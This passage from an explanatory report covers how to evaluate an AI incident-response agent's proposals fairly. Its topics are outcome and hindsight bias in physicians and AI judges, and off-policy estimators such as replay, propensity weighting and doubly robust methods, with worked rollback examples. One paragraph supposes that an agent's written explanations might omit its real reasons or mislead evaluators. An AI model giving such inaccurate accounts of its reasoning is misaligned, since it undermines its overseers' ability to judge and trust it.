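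Outcomes also affected whom the students trusted. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. But the classmate who lost had chosen better, because switching makes more sense after drawing a black card from the unknown deck than after drawing a red one. A company that widens an agent's permissions after several incidents turn out well could make the same mistake.

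### Doctors judging the same care with different endings

Experienced doctors show outcome bias too, not just students who rate imaginary gambles with little at stake and no professional standards to apply. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only the injury. Mild, reversible injuries became severe and permanent, and vice versa. A panel of experienced anaesthesiologists was about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was severe.

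A more recent experiment also included a group that did not learn the outcome. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent 191 Dutch physicians, most of them emergency specialists, four written cases from an earlier American study. Each physician randomly received a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. For three of the cases, the table shows how many physicians rated the care as adequate.

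| Case, with the quality of care that the researchers intended | No ending | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 8% | 24% | 5% |

Learning of a bad outcome nearly halved the share of physicians who approved of the care for abdominal pain, while learning of a good one made little difference. For chest pain, the good outcome had more effect, tripling the share who judged poor care adequate. Knowing the outcome can therefore lead reviewers to excuse a bad decision as well as condemn a good one. In shadow mode, an engineer's careless restart may escape criticism because the service recovered, and the agent's more careful proposal may then look unnecessary.

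The physicians showed hindsight bias in the same cases. When the case of the patient with abdominal pain had no ending, they put the chance of a bad outcome at 15% on average. Those who had read that the patient did badly put it at 32%. The physicians' years of experience made no difference to their ratings of care.

The fourth case, a patient with a headache, produced no detectable bias of either kind. The care was excellent, and physicians put the chance of a bad outcome at 7–8% whichever ending they had read. The American study had found the same exception, and Plaum and colleagues repeat its suggestion that outcomes matter less when the care is excellent. Physicians may also have treated the bad ending as bad luck because they recognised that it was rare.

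If that explanation is right, the risk that the outcome will sway reviewers in a shadow-mode review depends on the proposal. They would probably reject a plan to open a customer database to the whole internet whatever happened afterward. Knowing the outcome could sway them much more when they judge a rollback that might or might not suit the current data.

### How the ending gets into a review

Besides learning that a fix worked, the reviewer may also learn what caused the problem. The agent's proposal to roll back the release will look perceptive if engineers discover two days later that the release leaked memory, but the same proposal, based on the same evidence, will look like a guess if they discover a passing network fault.

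Once someone has found the cause, the right move looks easy because the search is over. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured how much of the difficulty lies in the search. GPT-5.5 worked on 181 medical cases that models could diagnose when they saw all the evidence at once. When it had to request evidence step by step, it was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests. Separately, the model reviewed each completed case, without the official diagnosis, and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh run given three of those facts was right in 73.5% of cases.

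Part of the gap arose because some requests repeated earlier ones or returned nothing, so three requests produced only about two new facts. But even when the number of facts was equal, the facts picked afterwards led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. A reviewer who sees the decisive memory graph at the top of a file has a much easier task than an agent that had to pick it out of hundreds.

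Case files can also contain evidence from after the decision, often in subtle forms. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, examined tests of medical AI built from old hospital records. They took 1,053 emergency admissions and asked four language models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses, using different descriptions of the same patients:

| What the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct after removing diagnosis names |
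|---|---|---|
| Details recorded at arrival, plus earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary of the kind that benchmarks use, written by a model from later notes | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Patient's history as written in the discharge notes | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Removing the names of diseases lowered every score but left the gaps as large as before. The later texts contained other clues, such as "melena" (black stools that often accompany bleeding in the gut). Some of these details were probably known at arrival, but the database lacks the notes that emergency doctors took at the bedside, so the gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The models were fairly small and old, but the pattern held for five of them and for a second group of patients.

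Incident summaries have the same weakness. "Errors began when servers read records in the old format" nearly identifies the cause without naming it, so replacing "data-format change" with a blank would not make the summary fair to use in a review.

Zhu and colleagues also tested six agents that could order examinations. On average, the agents scored 7.2 points higher with the benchmark summaries than with the arrival records, and 12.5 points higher with the discharge histories, but their ranking barely changed. A company may therefore be able to use leaky case files to find out which of two agents is better, but it could be badly misled if it uses them to decide whether an agent is good enough to act alone.

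The choice of incidents can also distort the verdict, even if every reviewer is fair. Plaum and colleagues point out that hospitals are more likely to investigate cases that ended badly, and so miss poor care that ended well. The same selection makes an agent in shadow mode look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents, the agent and the engineers disagreed in 400, and the engineers' action worked in 220 of these. Suppose the agent's proposal would have worked in 140 of those 220 and in 100 of the 180 where the engineers failed, giving it 240 successes to the engineers' 220.

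A company that reviews only the 180 failures will find 100 incidents in which the agent would have done better and none in which it would have done worse. It will miss the 80 successes that the agent would have turned into failures. Across all 400 incidents, the agent's net advantage is 20, but the review makes it look much larger.

### AI judges that know the ending

The evidence is mixed on whether language models used to grade agents share these biases. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 90 everyday situations and asked how likely certain results were. In other runs, Jhang told the models the result and asked what forecast they would have made from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash then gave the result a lower probability than in their real forecasts, the opposite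 of hindsight bias.

The models may have been overcorrecting, but Jhang does not identify a cause and notes that the models might have seen the situations in training. Short everyday stories are also very different from incident reviews. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Misaki Matsuura and colleagues that compared models' judgements of clinical timelines and did find shifts in the direction that hindsight bias predicts.

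An AI judge may also see what people decided in similar incidents. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such records on requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance claims. The records showed whether earlier requests were approved or denied, but not what happened afterwards. In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it three times out of six. The researchers then added three similar past cases with weak claims. The model approved the guest's request every time when those cases were labelled "approve", and never when they were labelled "deny".

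On 65 borderline requests, changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points, Claude Haiku 5.5's by 28.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 11.0. The study found no shift towards the labels in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Past cases still swayed the models' decisions after the labels were removed. Approval rates for all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points lower after they saw unlabelled cases that clearly deserved approval than after they saw ones that clearly deserved denial. A guest's complaint about getting only ten minutes of hot water seemed minor next to the case of a guest who had no water at all. Similarly, an AI judge that sees three past incidents in which a rollback was obviously right might become too strict about the checkout rollback, where the evidence was less clear.

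### Which remedies work

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is easy but not enough. Baron and Hershey reminded their students to judge the decision itself and the thinking behind it, but the bias still appeared. In the study by Yao and colleagues, a warning that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly reduced the labels' effect on DeepSeek from 39.0 points to 21.8, while a direct instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced it only to 29.1.

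Hiding the outcome has a much clearer effect, even without discussion or training. Among the Dutch physicians, 84% of those who weren't told how the case ended approved of the care for abdominal pain, compared with 44% of those who were told it ended badly.

The ending of a real incident is harder to hide than that of a written case. The engineer who handled it can't forget it, so someone else has to review the proposal. The file must also omit the engineer's action, the length of the outage and any severity rating assigned at the end. A company can test whether this has worked by asking reviewers to guess the ending. If 70% of incidents ended well, a reviewer who always guesses "well" will be right 70% of the time. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time either are very good at forecasting or have found clues in the file.

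The reviewer still needs the evidence that was available to the agent, and the company should save a copy of it when the decision is made. Assembling the file later is risky even if every item carries an earlier date, because knowing the outcome can influence which items are chosen. In the study *Frontier Autolab* (2026), for example, AI models ran imaginary firms through fifty years of technological change. A briefing for 1990 prominently featured a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began. The proposal existed by 1990, but choosing to feature it was not neutral, and the model that wrote the briefings also judged how each era had turned out.

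An engineer who already knows that the checkout release changed the data format could make the same mistake by including the one release note that mentions the change and leaving out forty that don't. Software can avoid this problem by saving everything the agent received, including the irrelevant alerts, before anyone knows what happened.

Freezing the file is not enough if an AI judge has already read about the incident, and news reports and published reviews of large public outages may be in its training data. Liu, Wei and colleagues found in *ExAnte* that models often use knowledge from after a cut-off date even when the prompt tells them to respect it. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) describes a more secure solution, training a separate model on text from before the date, but this takes a lot of computing power. For a company's own incidents, a model that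 was not trained on them is usually enough.

A company that wants to use later evidence can ask reviewers for a verdict first and then tell them what happened. The first verdict has the same protection as in a fully blinded review, provided that reviewers can't go back and change it. Once they know the outcome, they can judge separately whether the proposal was sound at the time and whether it would have worked. New facts about the cause may justify changing the second judgment. If reviewers also tend to lower their rating of the proposal's soundness after learning that the engineer's fix worked, and raise it after learning that the fix failed, the company has measured outcome bias in its reviewers.

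Reviewers who already know the outcome can try to explain how the opposite might have happened. For the checkout incident, they might write down how the restart could have failed and what the agent would then have prevented. This should remind them of arguments they overlooked because they knew the outcome, but Baron and Hershey's results suggest that it would help only partly. In one experiment, students gave more weight to the arguments for a physician's decision to operate when the operation had succeeded. The researchers found no such shift when the patient had made the decision, yet outcome bias still appeared, so overlooked arguments can't fully explain the bias.

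A loosely related technique for AI judges is to ask for several estimates. Jhang asked for five, each with a weight, and averaged them. This moved the estimates of Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its high setting, 4.5 points towards the outcome it was supposed to set aside. Jhang also tested whether models would give a high probability to a result after learning that it had happened. Asking for five estimates increased the error by 10.7 points for gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A company would have to test the method on the model it uses as a judge.

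### When the outcome is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its outcome is not always a mistake. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) asked when it is justified. In a reply, also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) said they had argued that earlier research failed to show that such judgements were biased. Lipshitz thought their reasoning was faulty and that psychologists could study how people use outcomes without settling the matter.

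Baron and Hershey's earlier paper explains when an outcome is evidence of a decision's quality by separating what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the judge doesn't know what a surgeon saw in the examination room before deciding to operate, a good result makes it more likely that the surgeon saw good reasons to do so. The result is not evidence of the decision's quality if the judge has all the surgeon's information. The experiments were designed to give judges all the decision-maker's information, so the outcome's effect on their ratings was a bias.

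An agent's proposal often nearly meets the condition too, because software can record everything the agent received. A reviewer who reads the full record knows at least as much about the incident as the agent did. The success of the engineer's restart is then no evidence of whether the rollback was sound. The engineer may have known something the agent did not, but that is a reason to give the agent better information next time.

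The condition fails when the record is incomplete. The agent may have read live measurements that nobody saved, or its written explanation may omit the real reasons for the proposal. Suppose it predicted that a restart would help for only three hours, and the errors returned after three hours. A reviewer who could not see the basis for that prediction should then rate the proposal more highly. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. This could apply to an agent whose explanations are unreliable.

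Outcomes are also legitimate evidence about what an untaken action would have done. Suppose that, before the restart, the evidence gave a 60% chance that the release leaked memory, a 20% chance of a passing network fault and a 20% chance that the data format had changed. All three stories predict that errors will fall after a restart, so the reviewer learns almost nothing at the twenty-minute mark. If errors stay down for a whole day, the memory leak becomes much less likely. Say that this would happen 5% of the time with a leak and 95% of the time in the other two stories. The chance of a leak is then

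(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.41 = 7%

and the chance that the data format had changed, in which case a rollback would have made things worse, rises from 20% to 46%. The reviewer should now doubt that the rollback would have worked better than the restart. Whether it was sound still depends on the original 60%, 20% and 20%.

Some researchers use hindsight on purpose. In *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), senior physicians read the full records of 94 intensive-care patients and labelled what the staff should have done in selected half-hour periods. The AI agents tested saw only the record up to that moment. Shen and colleagues wanted to avoid treating the staff's actions as correct by default. Their concern had some basis, since the physicians rated 5.2% of 2,196 recorded actions as potentially harmful, and 10% of the periods contained at least one such action.

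Labels like these are suitable for judging which action would have been best, although the physicians saw only how each patient fared under the care actually given. They are less suitable for judging whether an agent was careless. With one memory system, an average of 47.3% of GPT-5.4's recommendations matched actions that the physicians had marked as dangerous. Some of those actions may have looked dangerous at the time, and others only after a later test result or a sudden decline. Another group of physicians could label the same half-hours using only the earlier part of the record, which would help show how many of the actions looked dangerous at the time.

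## Estimating the result of untaken actions from logs

Reviewers who judge the checkout rollback are reasoning about a single incident, but a company with many similar incidents in its logs can also look at what happened when its engineers did roll back. In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents, the company could not observe what share of the mismatched proposals would have worked. It can sometimes estimate such a share, as an average, if it knows enough about how the engineers chose their actions.

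This is off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one policy, or way of deciding, to estimate how well another would do. The logging policy is the one that produced the records, here the engineers'. The target policy is the one the company wants to evaluate, here the agent's.

### Clicks on articles nobody saw

Recommendation websites ran into this problem early. In 2009, Yahoo's front page featured one news article at a time from a pool of about 20. The log recorded whether a visitor clicked on the displayed article and contained nothing about the others (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*). If a new algorithm would have picked one of the others, Yahoo had no result for that choice.

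Yahoo therefore showed some visitors an article picked at random. Li and colleagues used the resulting log for a method called replay. For each logged visit, they checked which article the new algorithm would have shown. If it was the one the visitor had actually seen, they kept the visit, and otherwise they discarded it. The estimate is then

replay estimate = clicks in the kept visits / number of kept visits

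Replay is like calculating a match rate, but it also uses the results of the matches. It works because the stories were drawn at random, regardless of who was visiting, so the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits. If Yahoo's editors had shown sports stories mainly to sports fans, replay would have made an algorithm that showed everyone sports look far too good.

The researchers compared replay with live results over ten days in November 2009. Some visitors saw random articles, and others saw articles chosen by a working algorithm. Replaying that algorithm on the random log gave daily click rates very close to the live ones. The researchers had to count repeated views of the same article as one visit, because the live visitors often saw the same story several times and may have grown tired of it. With 20 articles, replay discards about 95% of the log, but Yahoo still had enough data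 because its log held about 40 million events.

Replay is less suitable for an algorithm that keeps learning. According to *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014), a news story stays active for a few hours to two days, and its click rate falls throughout. An algorithm that receives only one visit in 20 during replay has much less chance to learn about a story before it disappears. An agent that learns from past incidents would be at a similar disadvantage, because the company's software would keep changing during the incidents that replay leaves out.

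### One hundred incidents

Suppose the online shop has a log of 100 error spikes in its checkout service. In each, the engineers rolled back with probability 0.2 and otherwise restarted the servers. That probability would produce 20 rollbacks on average, but by chance there were 25, and 18 of those incidents recovered quickly. The agent would have rolled back in all 100.

Replay keeps the 25 rollbacks and gives 18/25 = 0.72.

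Inverse propensity weighting keeps the same 25 incidents but counts each one several times. A propensity is the probability that the logging policy takes a given action in a given situation, here 0.2 for a rollback. The weight of an incident is

w = probability that the target policy takes the logged action / propensity of that action

The agent always rolls back, so each rollback has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each restart has a weight of 0. One rollback stands for itself and for four similar incidents in which the engineers happened to restart. With r = 1 for a quick recovery and r = 0 otherwise, the estimate for n incidents is

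weighted estimate = sum of (w × r) / n = (18 × 5) / 100 = 0.90

This estimate is higher than 0.72 because there were more rollbacks than expected, and their weights add up to 125 although there were only 100 incidents. If all 25 rollbacks had worked, the estimate would have been 1.25, which is impossible for a success rate. Such surpluses and shortfalls cancel out over many logs, so the method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off.

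The self-normalised form divides by the total weight instead of the number of incidents:

self-normalised estimate = sum of (w × r) / sum of w = 90 / 125 = 0.72

This estimate can't exceed 1 and usually varies less from one log to another, but it has a small bias when there are few records. It equals the replay estimate here because every rollback has the same weight.

The two differ when propensities vary. Suppose the engineers' overall rollback rate of 0.2 combines two kinds of incident:

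| | Within an hour of a release | At other times |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 80 |
| Propensity of a rollback | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Expected number of rollbacks | 16 | 4 |
| Share of rollbacks that work | 90% | 40% |

An agent that always rolled back would succeed in 50% of these incidents (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). But the engineers' own rollbacks would succeed 80% of the time on average, because they mostly rolled back when it was likely to work. Replay would report the 80%. Weighting each rollback by its own propensity gives

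(14.4 / 0.8 + 1.6 / 0.05) / 100 = 0.50

where 14.4 and 1.6 are the average numbers of successful rollbacks of each kind. This correction is possible only because the log contains the time of the last release. Weighting can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded, a problem that medicine and the courts know well.

### Adding a prediction

The company could also train a model on earlier incidents to predict how often each action works. The direct method applies the model to every incident in the log and averages its predictions for the agent's choice:

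direct estimate = average of q(situation, agent's action)

where q is the predicted chance of a quick recovery. If the model predicts 0.60 for a rollback in each of the 100 incidents, the estimate is 0.60. This is steadier than weighting, since it doesn't depend on how many rollbacks there happened to be. But if the model is wrong, applying it to more incidents won't help. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that such a model may be most accurate in the wrong places. A model trained on these engineers' logs would have seen four restarts for every rollback.

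Dudík and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions and then uses the logged results to correct them:

doubly robust estimate = average of [ q(situation, agent's action) + w × (r − q(situation, logged action)) ]

In the example, 18 rollbacks did better than predicted by 0.4 each, and seven did worse by 0.6 each. The correction is

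5 × (18 × 0.4 − 7 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.15

so the estimate is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. The surplus of rollbacks matters less than in plain weighting, because it now inflates only the correction.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. When both are somewhat wrong, its average error depends on the product of their errors. Suppose that rollbacks work 72% of the time, the model predicts 60%, and the company thinks the propensity is 0.25 when it is 0.2. On average, the direct method is 12 percentage points too low and plain weighting is 14.4 points too low, but the doubly robust estimate is only 2.4 points too low.

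Dudík and colleagues tested these estimators on nine public datasets with known right answers. They hid all but one randomly chosen result for each record and repeated this 500 times. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, as expected, since the researchers knew the propensities. The doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighted ones, and the direct method had a much larger bias than either.

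### When engineers rarely or never take the action

If the propensity is 0.02, the company can expect two rollbacks in its 100 incidents. The chance of exactly three is 18%, and the chance of exactly one is 27%. The table shows what happens if there are three rollbacks and all of them work, or if there is only one and it fails. The model predicts 0.60 throughout.

| Method | Propensity 0.2: 18 of 25 work | Propensity 0.02: 3 of 3 work | Propensity 0.02: 0 of 1 works | Propensity 0: no rollbacks |
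|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay or self-normalised weighting | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0 | Undefined |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct method | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Doubly robust estimator | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At a propensity of 0.02, each rollback has a weight of 50, so one lucky recovery adds half a point to the weighted estimate. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) gives a formula for the variance that comes from the random choice of actions. For each record, it is the average of

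r² × (1/p − 1)

where p is the propensity of the target policy's action. If rollbacks work 72% of the time, the standard error for 100 incidents is 0.17 at a propensity of 0.2 and 0.59 at 0.02. To bring it back down to 0.17, the company would need 1,225 incidents.

When the propensity for rollbacks is zero, the log contains no evidence about them. Off-policy evaluation requires overlap, meaning the logging policy must sometimes take every action the target policy would take. The direct and doubly robust methods still produce a plausible estimate of 0.60, but it comes entirely from the model. Plain weighting gives 0 because no logged incident matches the agent's choice, and it would give 0 even if every rollback would have worked.

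Overlap can also fail for only some of the incidents. Suppose the engineers never roll back in 30 of the 100, perhaps because those involve the payments database, and the estimated success rate in the other 70 is 72%. The agent's overall success rate could then be anything from 50%, if rollbacks always fail in the 30, to 80%, if they always work. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, recommend reporting this kind of range separately from sampling error, because collecting more incidents of the same kind reduces only the sampling error. Narrowing the range requires a change in what the engineers do. Bottou and colleagues also warn that self-normalised weighting gives wrong answers when the log covers some situations poorly. In this example it would give 72% for all 100 incidents, as if the 30 were like the rest.

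### From web pages to servers

These methods have worked well for websites. Bottou and colleagues tested weighting on Bing's search advertising, where an ad needs a minimum score to appear above the search results. For five weeks, they multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, and recorded 22 million result pages. They used these pages to estimate the effects of other minimums. They also lowered the minimum by about 18% on a separate group of pages, and the results closely matched the estimates. Randomising slightly raised the number of ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

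Bing's engineers knew every propensity because they controlled the random draw, but an on-call engineer doesn't choose actions at random. If the team's rule is to restart first, the propensity of an immediate rollback is zero, however many incidents the log contains.

Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues point out in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems* that cloud systems make random choices all the time, for example when they spread requests across servers, and that their operators could use the logs to evaluate policies they have never deployed. The actions in a log also vary when the policy changes. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) describes an earlier proposal to use this variation by estimating the probability that each policy was in force. If the shop switched from restarting first to rolling back first in June, its log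 contains both actions. But its software probably changed over the same period, so the incidents before and after June may not be comparable.

When software makes the random choice, it can record the probability of that choice at the same time. *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a service built at Microsoft that combines random exploration with this logging. When people make the choice, the company has to estimate the propensities afterwards, perhaps with a model that predicts the engineers' choice from the alert and the time since the last release. A crude estimate can be very misleading. In the example with two kinds of incident, a company that assumed a propensity of 0.2 throughout would estimate the agent's success rate at about 80% instead of 50%.

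Weighting also works only if the same actions recur. Two engineers who roll back the same service may type different commands, and the agent may write a third. If each exact command counts as a separate action, the agent's proposals will almost never match the log.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found that weighting can do badly with free text. The study compared five configurations of language models on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and used GPT-5's ratings as the standard of quality. Self-normalised weighting put pairs of configurations in the right order only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Making the weights more even raised this to 47%. Generating new answers and scoring them with a cheaper AI judge, calibrated on a small set of the GPT-5 ratings, gave the right order 94% of the time on average.

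The adjusted weights had passed a common check, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

For the 25 rollbacks in the example, the effective sample size is 125² / (25 × 5²) = 25. It falls when a few records have very large weights. In the study by Landesberg and Narayan, the adjustment raised it from less than 1% of the log to more than 80%. But evenly distributed weights don't help if the log contains few answers like those the new configuration would write. For each of the other models in the study, except a near-copy of the one that produced the log, only 19–49% of the logged answers were typical of that model.

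A company can't copy the method that got 94% right, which has a judge read newly generated chatbot answers, because it can't try a new rollback and see whether the service recovers. Landesberg and Narayan think weighting may still work when the choice is among a few tools, so the company could sort commands into categories such as "roll back", "restart" and "move traffic". This would produce more matches but hide possibly important differences. For example, rollbacks to versions 41 and 42 would count as the same action, even if only version 42 can read the current data.

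Most companies also have few incidents compared with Yahoo's millions of visits. *Lessons on off-policy methods from a notification component of a chatbot* (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did find off-policy evaluation effective for a troubleshooting chatbot with orders of magnitude less data than is usual in the literature. But a chatbot probably still has far more conversations than a company has serious outages.

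Estimating the rate of rare disasters requires much larger logs. Suppose one rollback in 200 destroys customer data. There is an 88% chance that none of the 25 logged rollbacks did so, which would make the estimated rate of data loss zero. If one of them did, its weight of 5 would make the estimated rate 5%, ten times the true rate.

For a few infrastructure decisions, the log shows what some untaken actions would have done. *Sayer* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studies how long a system should wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. If the system waits ten minutes, its log also shows whether the machine would have recovered within five, because the longer wait includes the shorter one. If the machine recovers on its own, the log shows what would have happened for every possible wait. But if the system never waits longer than three minutes, its log can't show whether a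 machine still down at that point would have recovered within four. The estimate has to allow for the log containing more information about some waiting times than others. When the choice is between a rollback and a restart, the log of a restart doesn't show what the old version would have done.

### How the weights multiply

When an incident takes several actions, the engineers have to match the agent at every step. If the propensity of the agent's choice is 0.2 each time, the weight of a complete match grows quickly:

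| Steps | Chance that the engineers match every step | Weight of a complete match | Expected complete matches in 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 25 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 125 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 3,125 | 0.03 |

With three steps, the log has a 45% chance of containing no complete match. If it contains exactly one, and that incident recovered, the weighted estimate is 1.25.

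The same thing happens with much higher propensities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which someone repeatedly decides whether to keep or replace an engine. The logging policy chooses each option with probability one half, so a record's weight doubles at each step where the logged action matches the target policy and drops to zero if any action doesn't. The variance of the weight is 3 after two steps and 1,023 after ten. In a log of twelve four-step records, only one matched the target policy throughout. At ten steps, the self-normalised estimate was undefined in 21 of 40 simulated logs because every record had a weight of zero. The doubly robust estimator had a typical error of 0.36, compared with 4.96 for plain weighting, but it used a model trained on 200 separate records.

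Rawat also describes a method that avoids the multiplication. It weights each state of the system, rather than each whole history, by how often the target policy would reach that state compared with the logging policy. In a simulation with 500 records of 64 steps each, this reduced the typical error from 285% of the true value to 13%. The method assumes that the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects the future. That was true in the simulation, but a snapshot of a live service could easily leave out a half-finished migration or a slow memory leak.

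Another option is to learn how the system responds to actions, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does, and to run the target agent in the resulting simulator.

### Attempts with language models

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) describes a small pilot of off-policy evaluation on an AI agent. The agent was a health coach that could search the web, run code on a user's health data or send email. Seven students used it in 23 sessions and rated 280 of its 350 responses. The researchers then estimated how other policies would have done, such as using a tool in every response or never using one.

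The researchers made the problem manageable by reducing each response to two choices: which tool to use (if any) and whether to be concise or detailed. The coach had not recorded its propensities, so they trained models to reconstruct them. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the choices occurred, was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. An error of that size matters most when the propensity is small. If the model estimates 0.25 for a choice whose true propensity is 0.10, the weight is 4 instead of 10.

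Ozolcer and Bae capped every weight at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. Always using a tool had the highest estimated total score, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using one scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198. The intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. It also depends on how the researchers combined the parts of the score, using weights that varied with users' health literacy. On the two unweighted parts, user satisfaction and a measure based mainly on whether the tools worked, never using a tool came out slightly ahead.

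The study also estimated results for four kinds of user. Always using a tool seemed to worsen both parts of the score for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. But the study had only seven users, fewer than two per group on average, so the finding could easily reflect one person's tastes. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that the sample is small and that the reconstructed propensities could bias the results. They also evaluated each response separately and do not claim to have estimated the effect of a policy over a whole conversation.

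*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids propensities altogether. It estimates how often people would prefer a new language model's answers to those of rival models, using human ratings of an older model's answers. AI judges first predict the ratings of the new model's answers. The method then corrects these predictions using the judges' errors on the old answers, much as the doubly robust estimator does, but it gives more weight to old answers that are similar in meaning to the new ones. To set the weights, it represents each answer as a point in a space where answers with similar meanings are close together. It then applies optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. An old answer can therefore be useful even if the new model would never have written those exact words.

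Xiang and colleagues tested the method on existing human ratings, so they could compare its estimates with the true preference rates. The table shows the average error when a group of small models, whose judgements the researchers combined with learned weights, acted as the judge:

| Model being evaluated (source of ratings) | OTROPE | Doubly robust | Plain weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | 0.049 | 0.088 | 0.414 |
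| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Chatbot Arena) | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.272 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.273 |

OTROPE's advantage is clear on Chatbot Arena but less certain on RewardBench 2, because its error there varied widely over ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.077. The older methods were also at a disadvantage because the researchers could not see the models' probabilities and had to approximate the weights. They would not have this disadvantage with recorded propensities.

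The method still needs overlap in meaning, though not in exact wording, so the old model must have written answers similar to everything the new model would write. It also assumes that the judges make similar errors on answers with similar meanings. That is plausible for chat but could fail for infrastructure. "Roll back to version 41" and "roll back to version 42" mean almost the same thing, yet a judge could be right about one and badly wrong about the other. Xiang and colleagues have so far applied the method only to single answers and leave longer interactions to future work.

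### What the estimate covers and what to log

At best, these methods estimate the average result of a policy, not the result of a single proposal. In the doubly robust estimate for the 100 incidents, each incident in which a rollback worked contributes 0.60 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.6, each in which a rollback failed contributes 0.60 − 5 × 0.6 = −2.4, and each restart contributes the model's estimate of 0.60. Neither 2.6 nor −2.4 can be a probability, and only the average of all 100 numbers, 0.75, is useful.

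To calculate such an average, a team would have to record the following for every incident, including the ones that went well:

- what the engineers and the agent could see when the decision was due, saved at that moment;
- which actions were available, in a fixed set of categories, along with the exact command;
- the probability of each available action, if software made a random choice;
- the agent's proposal, including a proposal to wait, and the version of the agent that made it;
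- the outcome, by a measure and a deadline that the team chose beforehand.

The probabilities are the hardest item to obtain, because someone has to let chance decide between real actions. The team could limit this to incidents in which the engineer considers both a rollback and a restart acceptable. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* similarly suggests staying close to the existing policy, because a good replacement probably won't differ from it much. The odds need not be even, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for a single target policy, the most precise estimates come from favouring actions that the policy prefers and that are more likely to succeed. A team that wants to compare several agents from one log should not set the odds to favour any one of them.

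If engineers accept both actions in 40 of the 100 incidents and choose between them at random with equal probability, the team can expect about 20 rollbacks with a known propensity of 0.5. Each rollback has a weight of only 2, and no hidden reason can have influenced the choice. The estimate applies only to those 40 incidents. For the other 60, where the engineers thought one action was too risky or clearly worse, the team still has to rely on reconstructed propensities, a model or reviewers.

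## What medicine and the courts found when they used such estimates

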